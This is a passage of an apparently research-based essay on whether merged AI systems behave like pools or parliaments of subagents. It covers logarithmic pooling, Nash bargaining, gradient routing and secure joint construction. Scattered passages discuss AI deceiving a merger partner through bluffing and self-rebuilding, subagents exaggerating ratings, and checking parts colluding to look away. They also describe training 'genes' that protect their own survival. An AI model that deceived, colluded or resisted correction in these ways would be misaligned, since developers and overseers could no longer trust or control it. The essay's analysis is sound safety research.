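These parts divide the probability outside the oasis 80 to 20, compared with 70 to 30 in the first pair, but this sharper disagreement is not why they lose. If both give the oasis 0.9 and keep the 80-20 division, their distributions become (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) and (0.02, 0.08, 0.90), and each part gains about 0.016, more than in the first pair. With this division, both parts gain only if each gives the oasis more than about 0.82. A shared favourite therefore helps only if each part gives it far more probability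 than its second choice.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo use the same idea to prove that any number of parts can all gain from pooling, given enough outcomes. Three outcomes are enough for two parts. In their construction, each part assigns nearly all its probability to a shared default, a little to a private outcome, and almost none to the others' private outcomes. The pool makes each private outcome much less likely than its own part does. For example, pooling (0.1, 0.001, 0.899) and (0.001, 0.1, 0.899) gives each private outcome a probability of only 0.011, and both parts gain because the default rises from 0.899 to 0.978. By this measure, both parts can benefit from pooling even when it nearly eliminates their private outcomes.

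### When some part has to lose

With only two outcomes, mutual gain is impossible. If part i gives the apple a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

A part that favours apples gains only if the pool favours them more than that part does. But the pool always lies between the two parts. If they give apples probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives them 0.79, so the first part loses and the second gains. If they give apples 0.8 and 0.2, the pool gives them 0.5 and both parts lose 0.42. An agent that only ever chooses between an apple and a drink therefore can't satisfy both parts in this sense.

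Plain averaging rules out mutual gain however many outcomes there are. The reason is easiest to see in another form of the gap:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole departs from the part and is never negative. A part can gain only if the whole has lower entropy than the part. An average of different distributions has higher entropy than the mean of their entropies, so at least one part has lower entropy than the whole and must lose. A logarithmic pool can have lower entropy than all its parts. In the first example, the entropy falls from 0.386 to 0.372, and the divergence is only 0.008.

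In some groups, no choice of weights lets every part gain from logarithmic pooling. Suppose there are three parts and three outcomes, and each part assigns probability 0.98 to a different outcome and 0.01 to each of the other two. A part gains only if the whole assigns its favourite a probability above 0.98. The whole can't do that for even one part, because the other parts always lower the favourite's probability.

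Dividing an agent into slightly different copies of itself generally doesn't help either. The copies' differences must cancel out for the whole to stay unchanged, and when those differences are small, the gains and losses they cause cancel too.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that a part can gain while smaller parts within it lose. The apple part in the first example is an equal pool of two smaller parts, roughly (0.601, 0.013, 0.386), which puts most of its weight on the apple, and (0.004, 0.032, 0.964), which puts most of its weight on the oasis. In the full agent, the first one's score falls from −0.73 to −1.09 and the second's from −0.17 to −0.45, even though the apple part gains. Whether every part benefits can therefore depend on how finely one divides the agent.

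### Dividing up a real network

The theory applies to the many networks that end by adding up contributions to a score for each option and using softmax to convert the scores into probabilities. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so any grouping of the contributions gives a logarithmic pool. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it would hold even for a network with random parameters. One can also split the final probabilities in infinitely many other ways, as with the "total" and "difference" parts earlier.

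Even a fixed grouping does not determine the parts' weights. A group's contribution to the scores equals its weight times its log probabilities, so the same contribution could come from a part with mild preferences and a large weight or from one with strong preferences and a small weight. In the first example, suppose the apple part has a weight of 0.25 and the water part 0.75, and their probabilities change so that both contributions stay the same. The apple part's probabilities become about (0.006, 0.001, 0.993), and it now scores 0.51 lower in the pool than alone, while the water part scores 0.24 higher. The agent has not changed, but pooling used to benefit both parts and now benefits only the water part.

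Lee, Kondor and Ngo do not claim to have found such parts in any particular network. They state that their results hold even if the parts do not correspond to identifiable circuits and people could not interpret them.

In *When Do Transformer Components Compose*, Ren, Lee and Kondor tested whether the gap measures anything real about trained networks. They sorted the components of three language models into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gap. Among random divisions, feasible ones were common in Llama 3.1 8B, rare in Pythia 1.4B and absent in Gemma 2 2B. A search algorithm found a feasible division in all but one of the trained conditions. When they scrambled the models' parameters but preserved their overall scale, random sampling and the search both largely stopped producing feasible divisions.

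The gap therefore depends on something that training produced. Ren and colleagues leave open whether that is a set of subagents or a more general kind of coherence. The search results are weak evidence for any particular set of subagents, since an algorithm that tries many divisions can find a feasible one even in a model where random divisions are never feasible. Applying the removal test to a group found by the search would give stronger evidence.

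### One network that behaves like two

Logarithmic pooling also describes the best policy for a merged objective under a common training method. Developers often reward a language model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from the base model, its version before this training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) explains that the best policy then multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty.

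Suppose two founders train copies of the same base model, one on r_A and the other on r_B, and both runs find the ideal policy. Call the resulting policies π_A and π_B. The ideal policy for 0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B is then proportional to

π_A^0.6 × π_B^0.4.

The base model's probabilities cancel because the weights add up to 1. The result is a logarithmic pool of the two policies, with the founders' bargaining weights as exponents. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* derives a related rule that adds up the scores of several policies, one for each reward plus a shared "negative" policy.

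Real training only approximates the ideal, but the approximation can be close. In one test, Hamidieh and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model to call software tools correctly and another to keep its thinking short. They also trained models on both rewards together. A suitably weighted sum of the two separate copies' scores closely predicted the jointly trained models' accuracy and length of thinking. Neither copy alone matched the jointly trained models on both measures.

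This is good evidence that a logarithmic pool can describe a merged network's behaviour, but that behaviour could come from two separate parts or from a single blended objective.

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained 20 copies of a model, each on a different reward, such as formality or diversity of vocabulary. The changes to the copies' parameters were nearly unrelated to each other, but the changes in behaviour overlapped heavily and varied in about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Parts identified from behaviour therefore need not match separate changes in the parameters.

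### Whether log probability measures a goal

Lee, Kondor and Ngo justify their measure of welfare by pointing out that language models learn by maximising log probability. However, language models maximise the log probability of text from the training data, whereas the welfare gap averages over outcomes the agent itself produces. Anything trained to maximise that average would learn to produce its single most likely output every time.

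A part can therefore raise its welfare without joining a pool, by becoming more decisive. If the apple part squared its probabilities and rescaled them, it would choose the oasis 99.3% of the time. Judged by its original probabilities, its score would rise from −0.386 to −0.124, compared with −0.381 in the pool. A gain from pooling may thus come from decisiveness that the part could have achieved alone, which makes it a poor reason for two AIs to merge.

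High probability can also reflect habit or expectation. When training penalizes departures from the base model, the reward corresponds to the change in a policy's log probability from the base model's, not to the log probability itself. Suppose that before any reward the agent ended up at the oasis 90% of the time, and at the apple and the water 5% each. Training on apples then raised the apple to 7% and lowered the water to 3%, and training on water did the reverse. Both parts still give the oasis 90%, but only because the base policy did.

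Measuring welfare by the change from the base policy reverses the result of the first example. With a penalty strength of 1, the apple part's expected reward is 0.008 on its own and −0.008 in the pool, and the water part's values are the same. The two measures agree when the base policy gives every outcome the same probability, but a pretrained language model's probabilities are far from uniform.

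### Whether mutual gain keeps the parts in place

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that if an agent has a division in which every part gains, every agent with sufficiently similar probabilities has one too. They construct each new part by multiplying the old part's probabilities by the ratio of the new agent's probabilities to the old agent's, and then rescaling. The result guarantees that a suitable division exists after a small training step, but not that training preserves any mechanism behind the original parts.

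The paper also models the "Waluigi effect", in which training a chatbot to play a helpful character ("Luigi") seems to make its hostile opposite ("Waluigi") easier to bring out. In the model, if Luigi gains weight while the chatbot's overall probabilities barely change, parts opposed to Luigi must gain weight or parts similar to it must lose weight. Under the same model, bringing out Waluigi before suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

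Mutual gain probably doesn't reliably predict which parts would survive training, because gradient descent optimizes the reward without calculating any part's welfare. In the second pair from the oasis example, if (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) are the ideal policies for A and B separately, their pool is the ideal policy for the equally weighted merged objective. Once training reaches this policy, no change to it would improve that objective, although both parts are worse off there by the theory's measure. To find out whether parts that lose welfare tend to disappear in practice, researchers would have to identify parts by ablation and track their welfare gaps across copies of a network saved during training.

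The parts in the theory also cannot act on their losses, because each is a fixed list of probabilities with no information about the other parts and no way to change its weight. A part with a negative gap has a reason to leave or resist but cannot do either, so the theory does not model rivalry.

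## What a parliamentary model of a merged AI requires

Someone who calls a merged AI a parliament may mean that it behaves as if delegates for A and B bargained over its decisions, that parts of its network really do bargain, or that its makers built a voting system around several separate models. Each claim needs different evidence. The comparison comes from the moral parliament, which was not a claim about networks.

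### The moral parliament

The parliamentary model is advice for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and sketched it informally in 2009.

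Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs count too but clams do not, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If she follows her most likely theory, she orders the pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, but this ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

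The main rival approach multiplies each theory's score for a dish by Kira's credence in the theory and adds up the results, as the merged objective adds up rewards. This takes account of the stakes, but it needs a common unit for the theories' scores, and there may not be one. It also means that a theory Kira gives very little credence can decide the result if its scores are large enough. In a parliament, a theory gets no extra seats for high stakes, though its delegates can give way on small matters to win on large ones. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

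An ordinary majority vote would leave 40 delegates powerless against 60. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Every vote then matters to them, and even a large majority has reason to offer a compromise. The parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes, so that an option with hardly any support never wins by chance. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates do not know the real rule.

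A merged AI could not rely on that trick. If training rewarded parts of a network when outcomes favored them, it would adapt them to the rule that actually decides those outcomes. It would not push a part that always wins under that rule to compromise.

### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a standard formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. Applied to A and B, it picks the option with the highest value of

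(u_A − d_A)^0.6 × (u_B − d_B)^0.4.

Here u_A and u_B are what the option is worth to each side, and d_A and d_B are the fallbacks, meaning what each side gets if they fail to agree. The exponents are credences in the moral case and would be bargaining weights in a merger. Measuring A's gains in different units multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. With a weighted sum, changing the units can change the choice.

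The fallback is hard to specify for moral theories, which do not really negotiate. As possible fallbacks, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst result available to each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the credence in it, and doing nothing. Two AIs that might otherwise go to war have a real fallback when they negotiate their merger, but the threat of war does not determine the fallback for each choice the merged agent then makes, such as where to walk.

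The formula's answer also depends on how one groups decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between two theories, one that gives most weight to extinction and one that gives most weight to not killing. If she takes the choices separately, the formula's answer is to toss a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 under both theories on the example's scales. If she takes them together, the answer is to let two die and give to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under both. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, as long as the two issues are separable under each theory. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of the weighted sum.

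### One choice under both rules

Suppose the apples-and-water agent meets a new board with an orchard, a spring and an oasis, and has time to visit only one. Each founder values every extra apple or drink as much as the last. If the founders don't reach a deal, the agent stands still and collects nothing, so the fallback is zero for both.

| Destination | Apples | Drinks | Weighted sum | Nash product |
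|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Oasis | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The agent goes to the orchard under the weighted sum but to the oasis under the Nash bargain, because the product of the sides' gains is zero wherever one side gains nothing over its fallback. If the oasis had 14 of each, the agent would go there under either rule.

A different fallback can reverse the outcome. Suppose the agent would also lose 10 stored drinks by standing still. B's side now gains 10 drinks from any deal, even one that brings no new water, so it bargains from a weak position. The product becomes 15.2 for the orchard and 14.2 for the oasis, so the agent goes to the orchard.

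Whether the agent can use lotteries also matters. With the fallback back at zero, the best lottery sends the agent to the oasis with probability 8/9 and to the orchard with probability 1/9. That lottery yields an average of 12 apples and 9.8 drinks, for a product slightly above 11. An agent that maximises the weighted sum gains nothing from a lottery here and goes to the orchard.

Going to the oasis doesn't show that the agent bargains, because a weighted sum with equal weights would also send it there. A poorer oasis, with only 4 apples and 4 drinks, is a better test. A bargain that excludes lotteries would still pick it, but no weighted sum would, because either the orchard or the spring scores higher than the oasis whatever the weights. Newberry and Ord use the same geometry to argue against weighted sums, which can never pick a compromise that falls below the straight line between two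 extremes.

Even if the agent visited the poor oasis, that would not show that it contains delegates. With a fallback of zero, the option with the highest Nash product also maximizes 0.6 log(apples) + 0.4 log(drinks). A network could learn that formula as a single blended objective with diminishing returns.

These two accounts give different results when a gamble is added. Suppose a door leads to the orchard with probability 0.6 and to the spring with probability 0.4. The Nash formula uses each side's average, 12 apples and 8 drinks, so the door scores 10.2 and beats the poor oasis. An agent that takes the logarithm of each actual outcome avoids the door, because it would end up with either no apples or no drinks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a drawback that the Nash bargain favors such gambles. They argue that people who like to split a donation between two causes would not generally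 be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum.

### What the claim about mechanism needs

The claim that parts of a trained network bargain needs much more than a pattern of choices. It requires:

- delegates that researchers can identify in the network;
- bargaining weights that stay stable or change by a known rule;
- delegates that can judge situations unlike those in training;
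- a procedure that turns their judgements into a decision;
- some protection for the delegates when someone retrains the network.

**Delegates.** A moral parliament reaches the same result whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten near-identical versions of it have nine each. Splitting a theory into copies also makes no difference in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, since x^0.4 × x^0.2 = x^0.6. Duplicate parts in a network would therefore be harmless, but other ways of dividing it would not.

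The merged objective can also be split into a "total" part, 0.5(A + B), and a "difference" part, 0.1(A − B), with shares of 5/6 and 1/6. An agent that adds up scores behaves the same under either split, but bargainers would not. On the board with 11 of each at the oasis, the orchard is worth 20 to both the total and difference parts, while the oasis is worth 22 to the total part and nothing to the difference part. They would agree on the orchard, whereas an apple part and a water part would agree on the oasis. Anyone who claims that a network bargains therefore has to establish who the delegates are.

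Experiments have found little that could serve as a faction in a parliamentary model. They have found at most a partly separable component for cheese in the maze agent, and perhaps a small one for refusal in the combined reward models.

**Weights.** A's 60 seats would have to exist in the network, not just in the training formula. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested how well training weights control the result by training a separate language model for each weighting of helpfulness and a second quality. With people's ratings, helpfulness and correctness both improved at every weighting, so the weights had little conflict to resolve. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers in 77% of comparisons, and each quality did better when it had more weight, as intended.

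When another AI supplied the ratings, truthfulness fell below its starting level at every weighting, even with 90% of the weight on it. The models had started to write very long, repetitive answers, and their scores rose when the researchers blocked the repetition. A founder could therefore negotiate a 90% share and still end up worse off than it started, at least by the chosen measure.

The balance can also shift after training. Trhlik and colleagues found that the rate at which a chatbot traded one outcome for another changed with the kind of text it was writing. Delegates whose influence depends on the situation might still form a parliament, but "60 seats" would at best describe their average influence.

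In Newberry and Ord's model, delegates suggest new options and trade votes on one motion for votes on another. To do this, a delegate needs to predict what its own side would gain from an option and what the other side would accept. The maze agent found its way to false cheese by routes that nobody had specified, which is some evidence of the first ability but no evidence of the second.

Newberry and Ord point out that a weighted sum is a kind of parliament in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins, but delegates may not negotiate or vote strategically. By this standard, any network that adds an apple rating to a water rating has a parliament, so calling it one is uninformative. The logarithmic pool of Lee, Kondor and Ngo is no closer to a Nash bargain, because it adds log probabilities and not the logarithms of each side's gains. Evidence of real bargaining would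 be one part of the network giving way on a decision in return for getting its way on another.

Existing evidence counts against simple majority voting among three or more parts. Suppose a third of the delegates rank the options apples, water, pears; a third rank them water, pears, apples; and a third rank them pears, apples, water. Majorities then prefer apples to water, water to pears, and pears to apples. The largest language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested almost never showed such cycles. The problem cannot arise with only two founders, because A's majority always gets its own ranking.

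A parliament can require a vote before anyone changes its rules, but a network's parameters change whenever someone runs another training step. If A's founder gained control and trained the network on apples alone, each update would be θ ← θ + η∇J_A, and a water part could not block it. Brown and Young's agents did keep preferences from earlier training, but nothing had pushed against those preferences, so their persistence doesn't mean they were protected.

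*On heterogeneous objectives*, an essay on AI safety, speculates that running gradient descent for a very long time on a very flexible network might produce "genes" that distort the training process to ensure their own survival. Such a gene would count as a faction, but the essay does not pursue the idea.

### Whether delegates would pay for information

Another objection to parliaments is that delegates may not value research into which side is right. Suppose a person's moral parliament could commission a study that would raise A's seats from 60 to 80 with probability 0.6 and cut them to 30 with probability 0.4. The expected number is still 60, as it must be if the seats already reflect everything the person knows. Neither side expects to gain seats, so neither will give anything up for the study, even though someone who is unsure about morality has good reason to want it.

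One remedy is for each side to make predictions as if its own theory were true. A's delegates would then put the probability that the study favours A at 0.8 and expect to hold 70 seats on average. B's delegates would put that probability at 0.3 and expect their seats to rise from 40 to 55, so both sides would vote for the study.

The objection is weaker for a merged AI, because its weights reflect what the founders agreed to, not how likely each goal is to be right. Delegates for apples and water would both use resources to learn where the apples and water are. They might not support an audit that could change the agreement, such as a check on how much each founder actually contributed, but a single agent trained on fixed weights would have no reason to run one either.

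### Trusting a successor that nobody can read

Dai's proposal that AIs could merge relies on an idea he credits to Tim Freeman, sometimes called secure joint construction. If AI A wants to prove to AI B that it runs a certain program, the two jointly monitor the building of a new machine that runs the program. A then shuts down and hands everything it owns to the new machine. B doesn't have to trust A's claim about its program, because B watched the replacement being built. The same method would let both AIs build one successor.

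In an online exchange with Dai, Richard Ngo objected that this solves the problem only if the program contains an explicit utility function. The founders could then read the function, check the weights and confirm that nothing else determines the program's decisions. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the founders can verify only which network is running by monitoring it together. Supervising the whole training run would not be enough either, because a network trained on a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal.

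Ngo also thought that the method could reward lying. In his example, an AI demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a bluff, but the AI could then rebuild itself, under supervision, as one that really does get angry, and so "prove" that its demand was honest. Dai replied that the parties could base the deal on records of how each AI was trained, and that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another's real goals. Ngo doubted this, because an AI clever enough to detect deception well would face an opponent equally good at deceiving. Another participant suggested that AIs might develop ways to reveal their internal workings to each other, on condition that both do so.

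Dai has elsewhere proposed a way to merge AIs that are neural networks. Each AI would isolate the part of its network that encodes its utility function, and the successor would maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. An AI that could not do this might lose out to others that could merge more easily. The proposal assumes that such a part exists and still works on its own. The removal and pursuit tests are meant to check both assumptions.

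Founders who cannot verify a blended successor may therefore prefer to keep some power divided. Ngo compares this to the way democratic countries tolerate a lot of inefficiency for the sake of trust.

### Building the separation in

The simplest way to guarantee delegates is to keep the founders' models separate and have a short, readable program count their votes. Each founder knows which model is its own, the voting weights are written in the program, and retraining one model leaves the others unchanged. However, the system has to run several models, so it loses some of the savings that made a merger attractive.

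The delegates may also exaggerate. On the board with 11 of each at the oasis, suppose each delegate rates the destinations from 0 to 1, and the program adds the ratings with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Honest ratings give the orchard 0.6, the oasis 0.55 and the spring 0.4. B's delegate can get the oasis chosen by rating it 1 instead of 0.55, which raises its total to 0.73. But A's delegate can respond by rating the oasis 0, which lowers its total to 0.4, so the agent goes to the orchard.

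The founders could avoid voting by dividing the agent's time. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, giving each cause a share that matches their credence in the theories behind it. An agent that spent 60% of its visits at the orchard and 40% at the spring would average 12 apples and 8 drinks per visit. This split is easy to audit, but it can miss an option that is better for both founders. If the oasis had 14 of each, both would get more by always sending the agent there.

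A founder who mainly wants to rule certain things out may prefer a separate guard to a delegate. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues argue that combining goals and moral rules in one policy makes it opaque, unreliable in new situations, and hard for people to challenge or verify. In their design, one module uses explicit reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A second module, which can contain almost any AI agent, picks the most effective permissible action, and a guard enforces the limits. B's founder could use this design to require that the agent always keep ten drinks in reserve, without understanding A's network. Their argument for the design is mostly conceptual, though they have built two prototypes. They acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a step counts as a permissible kind of action.

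Designers can divide a single system internally. In *Cultivating Divergent Multi-Objective Expertise in Multiagent Systems via Expert Ensembles*, Thakar and Tumer (2026) trained two agents, each controlling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, to move fast and save energy. Each agent had four expert networks and a router that blended their outputs according to the weights on speed and energy. This design scored 22% better than an undivided one with the same number of parameters on a measure of the range and quality of the trade-offs it could reach. The result is preliminary and comes from one task with five training runs per design.

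These experts are not delegates, because Thakar and Tumer did not assign one to each objective and have not yet analysed what each one does. Routers tend to give nearly all the work to a single expert, so the researchers had to reward this router for spreading the work out. During training, a separate network called a critic estimated speed and energy as two separate numbers, but the critic only guides learning, and the finished robot moves without it. Someone supplies the weights on speed and energy as an input at the start of each run, so the balance is easy to read, and whoever controls the input can easily change it.

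Tajmajer, and separately Dulberg and colleagues, kept one critic per objective and let those critics control decisions. This gives the founders something closer to delegates, but it also brings back the risk that the agent waits forever.

**Separate parameters.** A technique called gradient routing blocks some of the updates that training would normally make, so that chosen examples or rewards change only chosen parameters. In a merger, apple rewards could train one set, θ_A, and water rewards another, θ_B:

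θ_A ← θ_A + η ∇J_A

θ_B ← θ_B + η ∇J_B

A parliamentary model requires a separate reward for each of the two parts, which rules out training on a single combined score. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also drop out of training, because multiplying a part's updates by 0.6 would only make that part learn more slowly. The designers have to put the weights into the rule that combines the parts.

Such training could also create the rivalry that ordinary joint training discourages. If the agent adds up the two parts' ratings and each part learns only from its own reward, the apple part can get more reward by making its ratings large enough to outweigh the water part's, and the water part can respond in the same way. Limiting the size of the ratings would restrain both parts. Training each part only to predict its own reward accurately would also work, because exaggerated ratings would then count as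 errors.

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that separating the parameters may not keep the parts' activity separate. If the apple part and the water part share any layers, one founder's training could still affect the other's part.

Founders who want to change the balance later could try averaging the parameters of models trained at different weightings instead of retraining. Tsoi and Dönmez averaged pairs of models trained on either side of a target weighting. This helped, but the averaged models did not consistently match a model trained at the target.

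### Whether several objectives are safer than one

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that anyone who cannot achieve a goal safely with one AI should not expect to do so with two or more. *On heterogeneous objectives* replies that many working systems already have parts with different objectives. A self-driving car, for example, has separate parts for vision, control and route planning, and nobody has written down a precise overall definition of good driving.

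The essay warns that parts meant to check each other may collude. For example, suppose two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1, but if the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. If both steal and both interfere, each ends the day with −1, whereas if both steal and neither interferes, each ends with 1. Agents that meet repeatedly, or can make binding promises, therefore have good reason to look away, even though interfering with any single theft pays off.

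The essay argues that ordinary gradient descent does not push parts towards such deals, because it adjusts how a part responds to its inputs without rewarding the part for influencing its future inputs. In well-behaved training problems, a part is guaranteed to do about as well, on the inputs that actually came up, as any fixed alternative would have done. Always stopping thefts would have scored higher, so training moves the part towards stopping them. Neural networks do not meet the conditions for this guarantee, and the essay concedes that training might produce parts that are themselves capable of collusion.

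The essay's reassurance also doesn't cover the case closest to a merger. The essay advises against combining several goal-directed agents with conflicting long-term aims, especially if they can influence the design of the system they are in. One should expect them to pursue some combination of their aims, but it is hard to work out which. That would be a failure for a developer who uses rival AIs to keep each other honest. Two founders who merge want a combination of A and B, so they would worry instead that capable delegates might renegotiate the 60-40 split.
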